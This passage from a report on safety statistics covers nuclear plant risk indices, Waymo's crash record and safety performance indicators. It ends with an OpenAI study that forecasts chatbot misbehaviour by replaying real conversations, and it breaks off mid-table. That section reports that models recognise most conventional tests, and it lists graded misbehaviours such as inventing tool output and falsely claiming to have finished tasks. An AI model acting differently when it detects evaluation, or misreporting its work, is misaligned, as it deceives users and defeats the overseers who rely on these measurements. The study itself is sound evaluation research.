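Companies calculate each weight from the plant's own risk model. Under NEI's method, they multiply the core damage frequency by the share of it that involves the component's failure, then divide by the probability of that failure. In the two-barrier example, every accident involves the generator, so the share is 1 and the weight is 12 × 1 / 0.03, or 400 per million reactor-years, as before.

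The index measures the change in accident frequency from a baseline, so a plant with better equipment than the baseline gets a negative score. The index is green up to 10⁻⁶ per year (one extra accident per million reactor-years), white up to 10⁻⁵ (ten), yellow up to 10⁻⁴ (a hundred) and red above that.

### Updating from one failure or none

A company might try to start a backup generator once a month, or 36 times in three years. If it always starts, the observed failure rate is zero, but the generator could still fail in the future. A single failure would make the observed rate 2.8%, more than five times the industry average of 0.5%, though that failure might be bad luck.

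The index avoids these extremes by combining the plant's record with the industry's, using a Bayesian update. The calculation starts from a prior, a distribution that represents what analysts believed about the failure probability before seeing the plant's data. Here it is a beta distribution, whose parameters a and b act roughly like earlier counts of failures and successes. Its mean is a / (a + b). After the plant's data arrive, the estimate becomes

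(a + failures) / (a + b + demands)

where a demand is an occasion on which the equipment had to work. Take a = 0.5 and b = 99.5, which are very close to NEI's values for a diesel generator failing to start. The prior mean is 0.5%, and the prior counts for as much as 100 demands. NEI keeps a near one half for every type of equipment and adjusts b to match the industry's average, so the prior is weak for equipment that often fails and strong for equipment that rarely does.

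With a baseline of 0.5% and a weight of 10⁻⁴ per year, or 100 per million reactor-years, the results are:

| Failures in 36 demands | Observed rate | Updated probability | Change in accidents per million reactor-years | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.0037 | −0.1 | Green |
| 1 | 2.8% | 0.0110 | +0.6 | Green |
| 2 | 5.6% | 0.0184 | +1.3 | White |

If the company used the observed rate instead, a single failure would add 2.3 accidents per million reactor-years and turn the index white.

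Time out of service is added to the same total. If the reactor ran for 24,000 hours over the three years and the generator was unavailable for 120 hours more than its baseline, UAI would be 0.5% of 100, or 0.5 per million reactor-years. One failure and 120 extra hours of repairs would each be green alone, but they add up to 1.1, which is white before any adjustment.

The update reduces false alarms but also misses real declines. If the generator's true failure probability doubled to 1%, the chance of two or more failures in 36 demands would be only 5%. Even if the failure probability rose tenfold, to 5%, that chance would be only 54%. A real index is somewhat more likely to cross the threshold because it adds up several components and kinds of failure. Companies also pool the demands and failures of similar components within a system, so two generators tested monthly supply 72 demands instead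 of 36.

### Limits on the effect of failures

At some plants the generators matter so much that one failure would turn the index white even after the update. With a weight of 200 per million reactor-years, a single failure in 36 demands would give a score of 1.2. NEI's rules therefore cap the contribution of the most significant failure in a system at 0.5 per million. This lowers the score to about 0.2, and the index stays green unless something else goes wrong. In the table's example, the cap lowers the score for one failure from 0.6 to about 0.4 and the score for two from 1.3 to 1.1, without changing either colour. The cap does not apply if the uncapped index is above ten per million.

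The NRC had anticipated this difficulty. Its instructions for a trial of the index asked staff to count the cases in which a single failure pushed the index across the white threshold, and to define acceptable rates of false alarms and missed problems. The trial lasted 12 months and covered 20 reactors of varying design, according to the NRC's *Independent Verification of the Mitigating Systems Performance Index (MSPI) Results*. Staff compared the results with the older indicators and with inspection findings.

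A second rule deals with the opposite problem. If a plant has several alternatives to a piece of equipment, the weight is small and the equipment could fail repeatedly without affecting the score. NEI argues that whatever caused such a decline would probably affect other systems too. The system therefore turns white if the number of failures among similar components exceeds

4.65 × expected failures + 4.2

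where the expected number comes from industry averages. For 36 demands at 0.5% the expected number is 0.18 and the limit is 5.0, so the sixth failure turns the system white. If the weight were only 10 per million reactor-years, six failures would otherwise give a green score of 0.4.

This limit is very lenient. Even if the generators became ten times less reliable, there would be only about a 1% chance of six failures in 36 demands. More data does not make the rule much stricter, since a group of components expected to fail five times in three years can fail 27 times before crossing the limit. A paper held by the NRC on adapting the index to the AP1000, a newer reactor design, considered tightening the limits. It argued that the limits may be more valuable in a design with a larger safety margin, but warned that they were designed to limit false alarms. The NRC has since told inspectors that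 the index is not valid for the AP1000 and similar reactors.

### Pooling events from the whole industry

The performance index shows whether safety equipment is likely to work when needed, but not how often plants need it. The rate of unplanned shutdowns is a measure of that, but most shutdowns are fairly harmless, and the initiating events that account for most of the risk are much rarer.

Hamzehee, Youngblood and colleagues (2002), in *Risk-Based Performance Indicators*, looked for indicators with a closer connection to accident risk, in a study usually cited by its NRC number, NUREG-1753. Eide, Rasmuson and Atwood (2005), in *Integrated Initiating Event Performance Indicator*, summarise an uncomfortable finding from it. The NRC then had two shutdown indicators, one for all unplanned shutdowns and one for those in which the plant lost its normal means of removing heat. Together they probably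 covered less than 20% of the core damage risk from initiating events inside the plant. The rest came from events too infrequent to track at one plant over three years. (The second indicator later gave way to a count of shutdowns with complications, as NEI's *Regulatory Assessment Performance Indicator Guideline* (2007) records, so the figure describes the earlier pair.)

Eide and colleagues proposed counting these events across all 103 US reactors, in ten categories for pressurised water reactors and nine for boiling water reactors, the two types in US use. Some of their figures, with the average interval at one reactor worked out from their baseline rates, are:

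| Initiating event | Average interval at one reactor | Expected per year, industry | 95% limit | Count in 2002 | Count in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary disturbance (pressurised reactors) | 1.3 years | 47 | 61 | 30 | 62 |
| Loss of main feedwater | 10 years | 10 | 16 | 2 | 9 |
| Loss of grid power | 58 years | 2 | 5 | 1 | 11 |
| Loss of an essential DC circuit | 340 years | 0.3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
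| Steam generator tube rupture | 230 years | 0.3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The years are fiscal years, and the intervals count only time in operation. If nothing has changed, the industry's yearly number of events should exceed the 95% limit in no more than about 5% of years. The limit allows for random variation and for uncertainty about the baseline rate. The cloud company's test for lost records did not account for uncertainty about the baseline rate.

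Pooling data across reactors greatly shortens the time needed to detect a rise in the event rate. Under that test, detecting a doubling with about 80% power required roughly ten expected events. For losses of grid power, one reactor would take nearly 600 years of operation to reach that number, while the whole industry would take about six. For losses of an essential DC circuit, even the whole industry would take 36 years.

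The NRC combined the categories into a single number, the Baseline Risk Index for Initiating Events:

BRIIE = sum of Birnbaum weight × (current frequency − baseline frequency)

The weight for each category is the average chance that an event in that category leads to core damage. The index therefore estimates the change in core damage frequency at an average plant, and a few dangerous events can outweigh many minor ones. The NRC adopted the index in 2008, according to *Fiscal Year 2009 Results of the Industry Trends Program* (Leeds, 2010). If the combined value for the industry reached ten extra core damage accidents per million reactor-years, the NRC would report this and its response to Congress. In fiscal year 2009 the value was −2.4, slightly better than the baseline, and no category exceeded its limit.

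Weighting events by risk does not remove the noise from small counts, and can make it worse. Eide and colleagues calculated that two losses of essential DC circuits in 1999 pushed the index for pressurised reactors to about 11 per million. If those two events accounted for the whole rise, each had a weight of roughly 0.0006, or a 1 in 1,700 chance of leading to core damage. In the same simulations, the index for pressurised reactors would exceed 22 per million in one year out of 20 even if their underlying safety did not change. A high value is therefore a reason to examine the events behind it, but only weak evidence that the industry has become more dangerous.

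Checking many categories also produces false alarms. If each of the 14 limits on the full list had a 5% chance of a false alarm per year, and the categories were independent, at least one false alarm would occur in about half of all years. The real chance is lower because the limits for the rarest events have to be whole numbers, which puts their chance of a false alarm below 5%. Eide and colleagues also calculated 99% limits and suggested that experts choose between the 95% and 99% limits.

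Averaging across the industry also hides differences between plants. A loss of grid power counts the same whether the plant has four backup generators or two. A single badly run plant could have several events without changing the industry's total much, though its own indicators and inspections might reveal the problem.

### Scoring precursors

The NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor program scores individual events by their conditional core damage probability, the chance that the event would have led to core damage. Unlike the average weight in the Baseline Risk Index, this score reflects the actual state of the plant on the day of the event. According to Leeds, the NRC counts an event as a precursor if this probability is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

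The blackout of 14 August 2003, which cut grid power to reactors across the north-eastern United States, shows how the scoring works. Consider a plant with two backup generators, either of which can power the cooling pumps. Using NEI's industry averages, a generator has a 0.5% chance of failing to start, a 0.3% chance of failing in its first hour under load, and a 0.08% chance of failing in each hour after that. Over 24 hours this comes to about 2.6%. Suppose also that if both generators fail, there is a 5% chance that neither the return of grid power nor another cooling system saves the core. The conditional core damage probability is then

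1 × 0.026 × 0.026 × 0.05 ≈ 0.000035

The first number is 1 because the blackout has already happened. The result, 35 in a million, makes the event a precursor even if both generators ran perfectly. If one generator had been out for repair that day, the probability would have been 0.026 × 0.05, or 1.3 in 1,000, making the event a significant precursor. The 5% and the plant's layout are assumptions, and the NRC's scores for the reactors involved would depend on each plant's equipment.

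A faulty condition can qualify without any initiating event, as with the cloud company's disabled permission check. If one of the two generators is broken for 30 days, analysts multiply the chance of losing grid power in that time, about 0.14%, by the extra chance of core damage from the broken generator if power is lost, about 0.13%. The result is 1.8 in a million, just above the cutoff.

The rate of precursors fell between fiscal years 2001 and 2008. Leeds reports a p-value of 0.01, so a trend this strong would appear about 1% of the time if the underlying rate were constant. The rate of precursors scoring at least 1 in 10,000 also fell significantly, and NRC staff found no significant precursor in 2009. The series begins in 2001 because the NRC widened the program that year to include inspection findings and events such as fires and floods. This caused a jump in the number of precursors,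 so including earlier years would have mixed a change in counting with any change in safety.

These results are a less reliable guide to total risk than they seem. A count gives an event with a 1 in a million probability of core damage the same weight as one with a 1 in 1,000 probability, although the second contributes as much expected core damage as a thousand of the first. Minor precursors could therefore become less common while one serious event raised total risk. Adding up the probabilities would fix this, but the sum would depend mostly on the few largest and vary greatly from year to year. A year with no significant precursors is also weak evidence about risk if such events are rare anyway.

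Past precursors are also difficult to use as a check because analysts score them with the same kind of model they want to check. If the model omits a path to an accident, an event on that path gets a low score or none. A falling count would then be evidence that known problems were becoming less common, but it would provide little evidence about the omitted path.

### Where the estimates can go wrong

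**Missing accident paths.** Both indices use models of accidents that begin with faults inside the plant, and NEI excludes internal fires and flooding as well as external events such as earthquakes. These omissions have less effect because both indices measure changes. If a missing path does not involve the equipment concerned, it adds the same amount before and after and cancels out. If it does, the equipment's weight is too low. For example, a model without earthquakes understates the importance of a generator that the plant would need after one.

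Estimates of how much risk an index covers also depend on the model. Eide and colleagues estimated that the Baseline Risk Index covers about 90% of the risk from internal events, excluding flooding. The final version, the NRC's 2007 *Baseline Risk Index for Initiating Events*, gives a figure of about 60%. Both figures are a large improvement on 20%, but they are shares of only the risk that analysts had already identified.

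The equipment index also omits some faults that the models include. An early draft, the NRC's *Mitigating System Performance Index* (2002), left inspectors to judge simultaneous failures, common-cause failures, and faults that routine tests cannot find. Another NRC version of the list adds failures of parts that do not move or switch, such as pipes. The corroded lid at Davis-Besse was such a part, although it did not belong to one of the five systems. Under the current rules, if workers leave a hand-operated valve closed, this does not count as a pump failure, even if the pump would have failed in an emergency. The pump's time out of service counts only from the moment somebody finds the closed valve. Inspectors are meant to judge such cases, but they will have less time to do so after the NRC's cuts to baseline inspections.

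Companies decide which failures to count, under detailed rules. They exclude a failure found in a post-maintenance test if the maintenance caused it and they fix it before returning the equipment to service. This makes sense because the equipment would not have been in use, but it relies on the company to judge the cause correctly, and blaming the maintenance improves the company's score.

Companies may also estimate how often they run tests instead of counting, and need to revise the estimate only if the total changes by more than 25%. Such errors have little effect on the result. If the generator had started 30 times instead of 36, two failures would give an updated probability of 0.0192 instead of 0.0184. The baseline for planned maintenance matters more. A company can raise it when its maintenance practices change, which lowers the index. If the change would add more than 0.01 accidents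 per million reactor-years, the company must revise its risk model first.

Before the index began, concern about the quality of these risk models led the NRC to set up a group to decide what standard they should meet (Parry, 2004, *Recommendations of the MSPI PRA Quality Task Group*). Under the rules that followed, a panel of industry and NRC experts makes binding decisions on disputes. Nobody may use a more accurate calculation to challenge a plant's result. This prevents a company from switching methods after a bad quarter, but it also means that a known approximation error can go uncorrected.

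The equipment index accounts for failures with a shared cause by multiplying the weights. For backup generators, the standard multiplier is 1.25 at most plants and 3 at a few. This assumes that shared-cause failures increase in proportion to single failures. The multiplier applies only within a system, so it does not account for anything that would disable two different systems at once.

The rules for counting failures also miss some faults that affect several components. If a faulty relay stops only one pump, the company counts a pump failure, but if it stops several monitored pumps or valves, the company counts no failure, because the relay does not belong to any one of them. The more dangerous fault therefore has less effect on the index, and although inspectors can still assess it, the score gives them no reason to do so.

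The 2003 blackout shows that an assumption of independence can fail badly. Reactors lost grid power eleven times that fiscal year, compared with an average of 1.6. If they lost power independently at the baseline rate, the chance of eleven or more losses in a year would be about one in a million. The count was high because one grid fault affected many plants at once, a possibility the industry-wide limits did not allow for. It did not mean that the frequency had permanently risen.

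The NRC later excluded the blackout from the data when it set the limit for a related indicator, the number of safety-system activations. Leeds explains that such an extreme event would have distorted the analysis, and that leaving it out made the limit stricter. Excluding the event is sensible for an alarm, which should go off if the same thing happens again, but it would be a mistake when estimating long-term risk, because rare events that affect many plants may account for much of the total.

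The accident record is too short to show how accurate the models are. US plants ran for roughly 2,300 reactor-years between 2001 and 2025, or about 93 a year, without a core damage accident. By the rule of three, this rules out only a frequency above 1,300 per million reactor-years, which is 13 times the increase that would turn the equipment index red. Ruling out a frequency above 100 per million would take 30,000 reactor-years without an accident, or more than 300 years at the present rate.

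## Crash rates and safety indicators for driverless cars

Driverless cars build up exposure much faster than reactors do, and their operators can measure it in miles. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was adding about 17 million miles a month in the spring of 2026. That is enough to measure its cars' injury rate, but not yet their fatality rate.

### How many miles would be enough?

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were safe. Human drivers in the US had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If a fleet drives n miles without a death, it has shown with confidence C that its chance of avoiding a death in any given mile is at least R, where

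n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

With C = 0.95 and R = 0.9999999891, which corresponds to the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, n is 275 million miles. The rule of three, which divides 3 by that rate, gives the same answer.

The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. By the same method, a fleet with one death would need about 435 million miles, and a fleet with two would need 580 million. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that estimating a death rate near the human one to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Showing that driverless cars were 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, would take 11 billion. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. At the time of the study, Google's fleet had 55 cars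 and had covered 1.3 million miles since 2009.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. That still seems right. Waymo got its mileage by running a commercial service, so most of the evidence arrived after the public was exposed to the risk. But Kalra and Paddock's estimate of 11 billion miles is for a car only slightly safer than a human driver. If driverless cars had 80% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, 580 million miles would give a better than 80% chance of showing that they were safer. At its 2026 pace, Waymo would reach that mileage around the end of 2027.

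### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes a comparison of crashes involving its cars with those of human drivers in five urban areas. It covers 271.3 million miles up to June 2026, all without a human driver in the car. The company counts every crash involving contact with one of its cars, whoever was at fault, unless the car was parked in a valid space. It classifies each crash by the worst injury to anyone involved, and estimates how many crashes of each severity human drivers would have had over the same distance.

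| Worst outcome of the crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals are exact Poisson intervals that treat the human rate as known, so they reflect only the randomness in Waymo's crash counts.

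There are enough injury and airbag crashes to support a conclusion about both. Three serious crashes are also enough to show a large improvement, because human drivers would have had many more, but too few to show whether the true reduction is closer to 85% or 99%. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and marks the case "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. Confirming three more cases as serious would lower the estimated reduction to 90%.

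Waymo does not publish deaths as a separate category, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even no deaths over that distance would be only just statistically distinguishable from the human rate. The national rate is also a poor comparison because it includes motorways and rural roads, while Waymo's analysis covers city streets.

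Results for individual cities become unreliable sooner than the combined results. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Over the same mileage, human drivers would have had about ten serious crashes in Los Angeles, 3.6 in Austin and 1.9 in Atlanta. Zero crashes is therefore good evidence of a reduction in Los Angeles. But cars exactly as dangerous as the average human driver would have a 3% chance of no serious crashes over the Austin mileage and a 15% chance over the Atlanta mileage.

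The improvement also varies by crash type. At intersections, Waymo had 15 crashes with injuries, compared with 404 expected. The improvement was much smaller for front-to-rear crashes, which make up almost half of its injury crashes, with 88 compared with 169 expected. Waymo had 9 head-on crashes with an airbag deployment, compared with 13 expected, and does not report this difference as significant.

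### How fair is the human benchmark?

Waymo calculates its human benchmark from police crash records and traffic volumes in the counties where it operates, limited to passenger vehicles on similar types of road. It then gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes per mile.

Crash rates can only be compared if they use the same unit. In 2022, the US had 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. Waymo's rate is for crashed vehicles, because the company counts its own cars and their miles. Comparing it with the national rate of 1.9 crashes would make Waymo's cars look almost twice as dangerous as they are.

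Police records miss many minor crashes, while Waymo has to report its own. The company therefore raises the human figure for injury crashes, assuming that 32% go unreported. Without this adjustment, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 700, and the reduction from 82% to 74%. The 32% estimate is national and may not suit these cities, but the reduction is large with or without it. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious crashes or airbag deployments, so it probably slightly understates the reductions in those categories.

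Other differences are harder to correct. The benchmark does not account for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. It also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so the comparison measures the effect of replacing average driving, which is a lower standard than a sober driver in a new car. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, did account for the age of cars. It found that over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. Analysts also object that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). All of these results would therefore be weak evidence of how safe the cars are in a snowy city or on a country road.

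Waymo employees did the main analysis, but they have published the crash list and the mileage so that others can repeat it. An earlier version covering 56.7 million miles passed peer review at *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. In its summary of that study, Waymo reports 92% fewer crashes with pedestrian injuries and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. At 271 million miles, the figures are 93% and 96%.

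Waymo's researchers have used simulation to study deaths. They reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put Waymo's software in the place of one of the drivers. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about the kinds of fatal crashes human drivers have, but it doesn't cover failures that only a computer would make, because the reconstructed crashes include none.

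### Do old miles count after a software update?

The 271 million miles come from many versions of the software. Waymo defends pooling them by arguing that splitting the data by version would leave too little in each part, and that recent miles dominate the total. It also notes that researchers studying automatic braking commonly pool data from several manufacturers' systems.

Pooling miles across software versions is a reasonable way to measure how Waymo's service has affected road safety so far. The pooled miles are much weaker evidence about the version now on the road, because an update could introduce a fault that earlier miles could not have revealed. Waymo accepts that these are separate questions and says it tests each new release against the company's own acceptance criteria before using it.

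Using only the new version's miles, the company would need about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show with 95% confidence that the new version was safer than human drivers. The whole fleet drives that far in less than a month. To show that the new version was no worse than the old one, which had three serious crashes in 271 million miles, the company would need another 271 million miles without a serious crash. That would take 16 months at the pace of spring 2026, and by then there would probably be a newer version.

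A change in safety can be detected sooner by counting less serious crashes. Waymo has about 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. Detecting a doubling of that rate takes about ten expected crashes, as with the lost customer records, or about 15 million miles. Detecting a rise of one-fifth takes about 165 expected crashes, or nearly 250 million miles. An update that made the cars slightly more dangerous could therefore go unnoticed in the crash data for more than a year.

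Cumulative totals can also give a false impression of progress. The reduction in serious crashes was 92% in Waymo's update at 170 million miles, 94% in Waymo (2026) at 220 million, and 95% at 271 million. Each percentage corresponds to a total of roughly three crashes, so the percentage apparently rose because the cars drove more miles without another serious crash. Even if the rate had stayed at three per 170 million miles, there would have been about a 17% chance of no serious crash in the next 100 million. The newer software may be better, but these figures are not enough to show that it is.

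An analyst could compromise by counting each old mile as a fraction of a new one. The reactor equipment index uses a similar method, weighting the industry's record as equal to about 100 generator tests. The fraction is hard to choose, and it depends on how much the engineers changed and how well they understand the effects. Old miles should count almost fully if the only change is a new voice for passenger announcements, but much less after a change to the system for recognising pedestrians, at least for crashes involving pedestrians.

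### Hard braking and near-collisions

Since serious crashes are rare, an operator might track events that happen every day, such as hard braking or close passes. The usual measure of a near-collision between two cars in the same lane is time-to-collision, the gap between them divided by the speed at which it is closing. A car 20 metres behind another and gaining on it by 10 metres per second has a time-to-collision of two seconds. The operator could count how many times per thousand miles this figure falls below some limit.

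Such a count is useful only if it rises and falls with injuries. Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of self-driving cars, calls it "a pretty good bet" that many near misses will eventually lead to something worse (Koopman, 2020, *Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics (Metrics Episode 14)*). This is a plausible judgement rather than a measured ratio. He also warns that the known ratio of minor to severe crashes for human drivers may not hold for self-driving cars.

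Waymo's injury crashes have been serious less often than those of human drivers. In the human benchmark, about one injury crash in 18 involves a serious injury or death. At that ratio, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would include about ten serious ones, but there were three. If the human ratio held for Waymo, the chance of three or fewer would be less than 1%. The mix of crashes may partly explain the difference, since front-to-rear collisions account for 48% of Waymo's injury crashes and 17% of those expected from human drivers.

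In this case the human ratio overstated the danger, but it could just as easily understate it for another system. The ratio could also change after an update, and it would take years of serious crashes to find out. That is one link in the chain, from minor injuries to serious ones. The link from hard braking to injuries is probably weaker, for three reasons:

- Hard braking is sometimes the right response. A car that stops abruptly for a child adds to the count, while a car that never detects the child doesn't brake at all.
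- Some hard braking is a fault in itself. Koopman gives the example of a car that mistakes cracks in the road for an obstacle and makes a panic stop, which could cause the car behind to hit it. An operator has to separate these stops from the necessary ones.
- Engineers can lower the count without making the car safer. Gentler braking reduces the number of hard stops even if it leaves less room in front of pedestrians.

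Time-to-collision has a related weakness. Traffic engineers developed it around how long human drivers take to react, so a time-to-collision of two seconds may not indicate the same risk when a computer is driving. The simple version also assumes that both cars hold their speed and direction, so it would give no warning if the car in front changed lanes to reveal a boulder.

An operator could still learn something by checking whether releases or districts with more near-collisions also have more injury crashes. Waymo probably has enough injury crashes for a rough version of this test, but it doesn't have enough serious ones to run the test on those alone.

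### Indicators tied to a claim

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires a developer to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is safe for a given use in a given environment. The argument breaks the overall claim of safety into smaller claims, down to details such as how often a computer may crash. A safety performance indicator tests whether one of these claims holds in practice.

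*A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an SPI as a measured quantity with a threshold, attached to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and someone has to fix the argument or the car. How smoothly the car corners may matter to passengers, but it is an SPI only if a safety claim depends on it.

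Koopman's examples mostly concern faults that a backup would otherwise hide. Suppose a car has two computers, either of which can drive it, and the safety case is based on each failing once a year. If one actually fails every ten minutes, passengers may not notice because the other takes over, but both will fail together far sooner than the designers calculated. A fallback that should work 99% of the time but works only 90% of the time fails ten times as often as planned. The clogged filters at Davis-Besse were a similar warning.

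**A claim about pedestrians.** Consider a car with a camera, a radar and a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The car acts on whatever at least two of the three detect. The safety case claims that each sensor misses no more than 1 in 1,000 pedestrians near the car's path, and that the sensors miss them independently. The chance that two or more miss the same person is then about

3 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 3 in a million

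The company can measure each sensor's misses by counting how often the other two detect a pedestrian and it does not. In 100,000 encounters, each sensor can be expected to miss about 100 pedestrians.

Koopman describes how such a claim could fail. A developer who collects training data in cool weather may have almost no pictures of people in shorts. The software then learns that brown shapes rising from the ground with green on top are bushes, so in summer it can mistake a person in shorts and a green shirt for a bush. Suppose that in the first warm week the camera misses 1,000 of 100,000 pedestrians. The radar and lidar still detect nearly all of them, so the car stops and may record no near-collisions. But the chance of two sensors missing the same person has risen from 3 to 21 in a million. The indicator would show this from one week's data, while a sevenfold rise in such a rare failure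 might take much longer to appear in crashes.

The claim that the sensors fail independently needs its own indicator. Suppose each sensor misses 1 in 1,000 pedestrians, the most its limit allows, but a tenth of the people the camera misses are also invisible to the lidar. Double misses then rise to at least 100 in a million, over 30 times the rate expected if failures were independent, although no sensor exceeds its limit. In 100,000 encounters there would be about ten double misses instead of 0.3. The car treats a detection by only one of the three sensors as a false alarm, so engineers would have to identify double misses by checking later recordings, when the car was closer. Comparing the sensors cannot reveal a pedestrian whom all three miss.

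Some claims allow no exceptions, so a single event disproves them. For example, a driverless car's developer might assume that no pedestrian can go from standing still to 20 miles per hour. If one does, it could be a sprinter, but Koopman thinks it more likely that rental scooters have arrived in town and that the developer needs to account for them. The developer can act on that one event without waiting for a trend.

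Other claims allow for some failures. Koopman and Kane give the example of a budget of one incident per 100 million kilometres. One incident does not disprove such a claim, so the company has to look at the history of the whole fleet. If the fleet has driven 10 million kilometres, a system that exactly meets the budget has a 10% chance of at least one incident and a 0.5% chance of two or more. One incident is therefore a reason to investigate, and two are fairly strong evidence that the claim is false. For the rarest events, these indicators are limited by the same shortage of data as any other count.

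Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, also note that a violated indicator shows that a claim is false, but a claim can be false without its indicator being violated. A safety case is too large for every claim to have an indicator, and the developer may have left out the claim that matters. Ratiu and colleagues propose monitoring the indicators by counting accidents that happened without any earlier violation lower down in the argument. This is a sensible check, but it gives little information while accidents are few.

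According to Ratiu and colleagues, UL 4600 also requires developers to record which product configuration each measurement came from and to consider whether a software update calls for new indicators. These records let analysts discard the data for the parts that changed and keep the rest, though they don't settle how much miles driven before the update should count. In the pedestrian example, new camera software would restart the count of camera misses but not the count of radar misses.

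### What companies have to report

US regulators see much less than this. NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes under its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. According to the Department of Transportation, the current version, the third amendment, dates from April 2025 and took effect on 16 June that year. In May 2026 NHTSA asked for approval to keep collecting the reports.

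PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes* (2026) summarises NHTSA's crash reporting rules, which apply if the automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. For driverless cars, the listed outcomes are a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, a vehicle towed away, or a collision with a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian. Companies must report specified crashes within five days, and other incidents and updates by the 15th of the following month. NHTSA expects about 9,600 reports a year from 110 companies and publishes them monthly after removing personal and confidential business information.

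The 30-second rule is a useful precaution, because otherwise a company could avoid reporting a crash if its system switched off just before impact. But Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who work at Waymo, note that the public reports don't include the miles driven. Anyone can calculate Waymo's crash rate because Waymo chooses to publish its mileage. For a company that doesn't, the reports give a numerator without a denominator, as do the AI incident databases. The listed outcomes also exclude near-collisions and missed detections, so if a car's camera system increasingly failed to detect people in shorts, the fault would not appear in the federal data until a car hit one of them.

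## OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour rates in ChatGPT

ChatGPT's logs contain the denominator that the federal crash reports lack, so OpenAI can grade a sample of the chatbot's replies and calculate what fraction are bad. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) used the logs to forecast how often a new model would misbehave, then compared the forecasts with what happened after release. They give rates per 100,000 assistant turns, where a turn is one reply.

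AI companies usually test new models on prompts chosen to be difficult. These tests can show how a model handles hard cases, but not how often it will give a bad reply in ordinary use. Models also often recognise a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of the conventional test transcripts as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations.

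### Replaying conversations with an unreleased model

The method has five steps:

1. Researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep the conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Researchers fix a grader for each kind of misbehaviour. A grader is an automated classifier, here a language model with written instructions, that labels each reply as showing the misbehaviour or not. The share of replies it flags becomes the forecast.
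5. After release, researchers run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, so by this measure they were about as natural as real ones.

Replaying also eases the problem Waymo has with old miles, because a new language model can answer hundreds of thousands of old messages before its public release. Only one reply in each replayed conversation is new, so replaying can't show how a user would respond to it, or how a conversation might go wrong over many turns. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments and saw no meaningful improvement in the estimates.

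The study covered the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they reply. It used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. The graders looked for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as hate speech or replies that reinforce a user's delusions. The other nine mostly concerned dishonest or evasive behaviour, such as inventing a tool's output or claiming to have finished a task.

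Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded Temporary Chats, conversations by OpenAI employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, conversations with attached files, and all use through Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) or the API, which connects other companies' software to the models. The rates are therefore weak evidence about agents that can delete files or change other systems.

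### How accurate the forecasts were

For nine of the categories, Williams and colleagues could compare the replay with OpenAI's usual test, Challenging Prompts, which consists of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Three model changes gave 27 comparisons. In 13 of them, the observed rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Across all 27, the replay was correct in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

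Three of the five cases that make up the gap between 12 and 7 concern extremism. None of the models gave an unsafe reply to the extremism prompts, so Challenging Prompts predicted no change, which Williams and colleagues counted as wrong. This is fair, since the test gave no warning. But when Challenging Prompts did predict a direction, it was right in 7 of 10 cases, compared with 9 of the same 10 for the replay.

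The replay also predicts the rates themselves. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 turns:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
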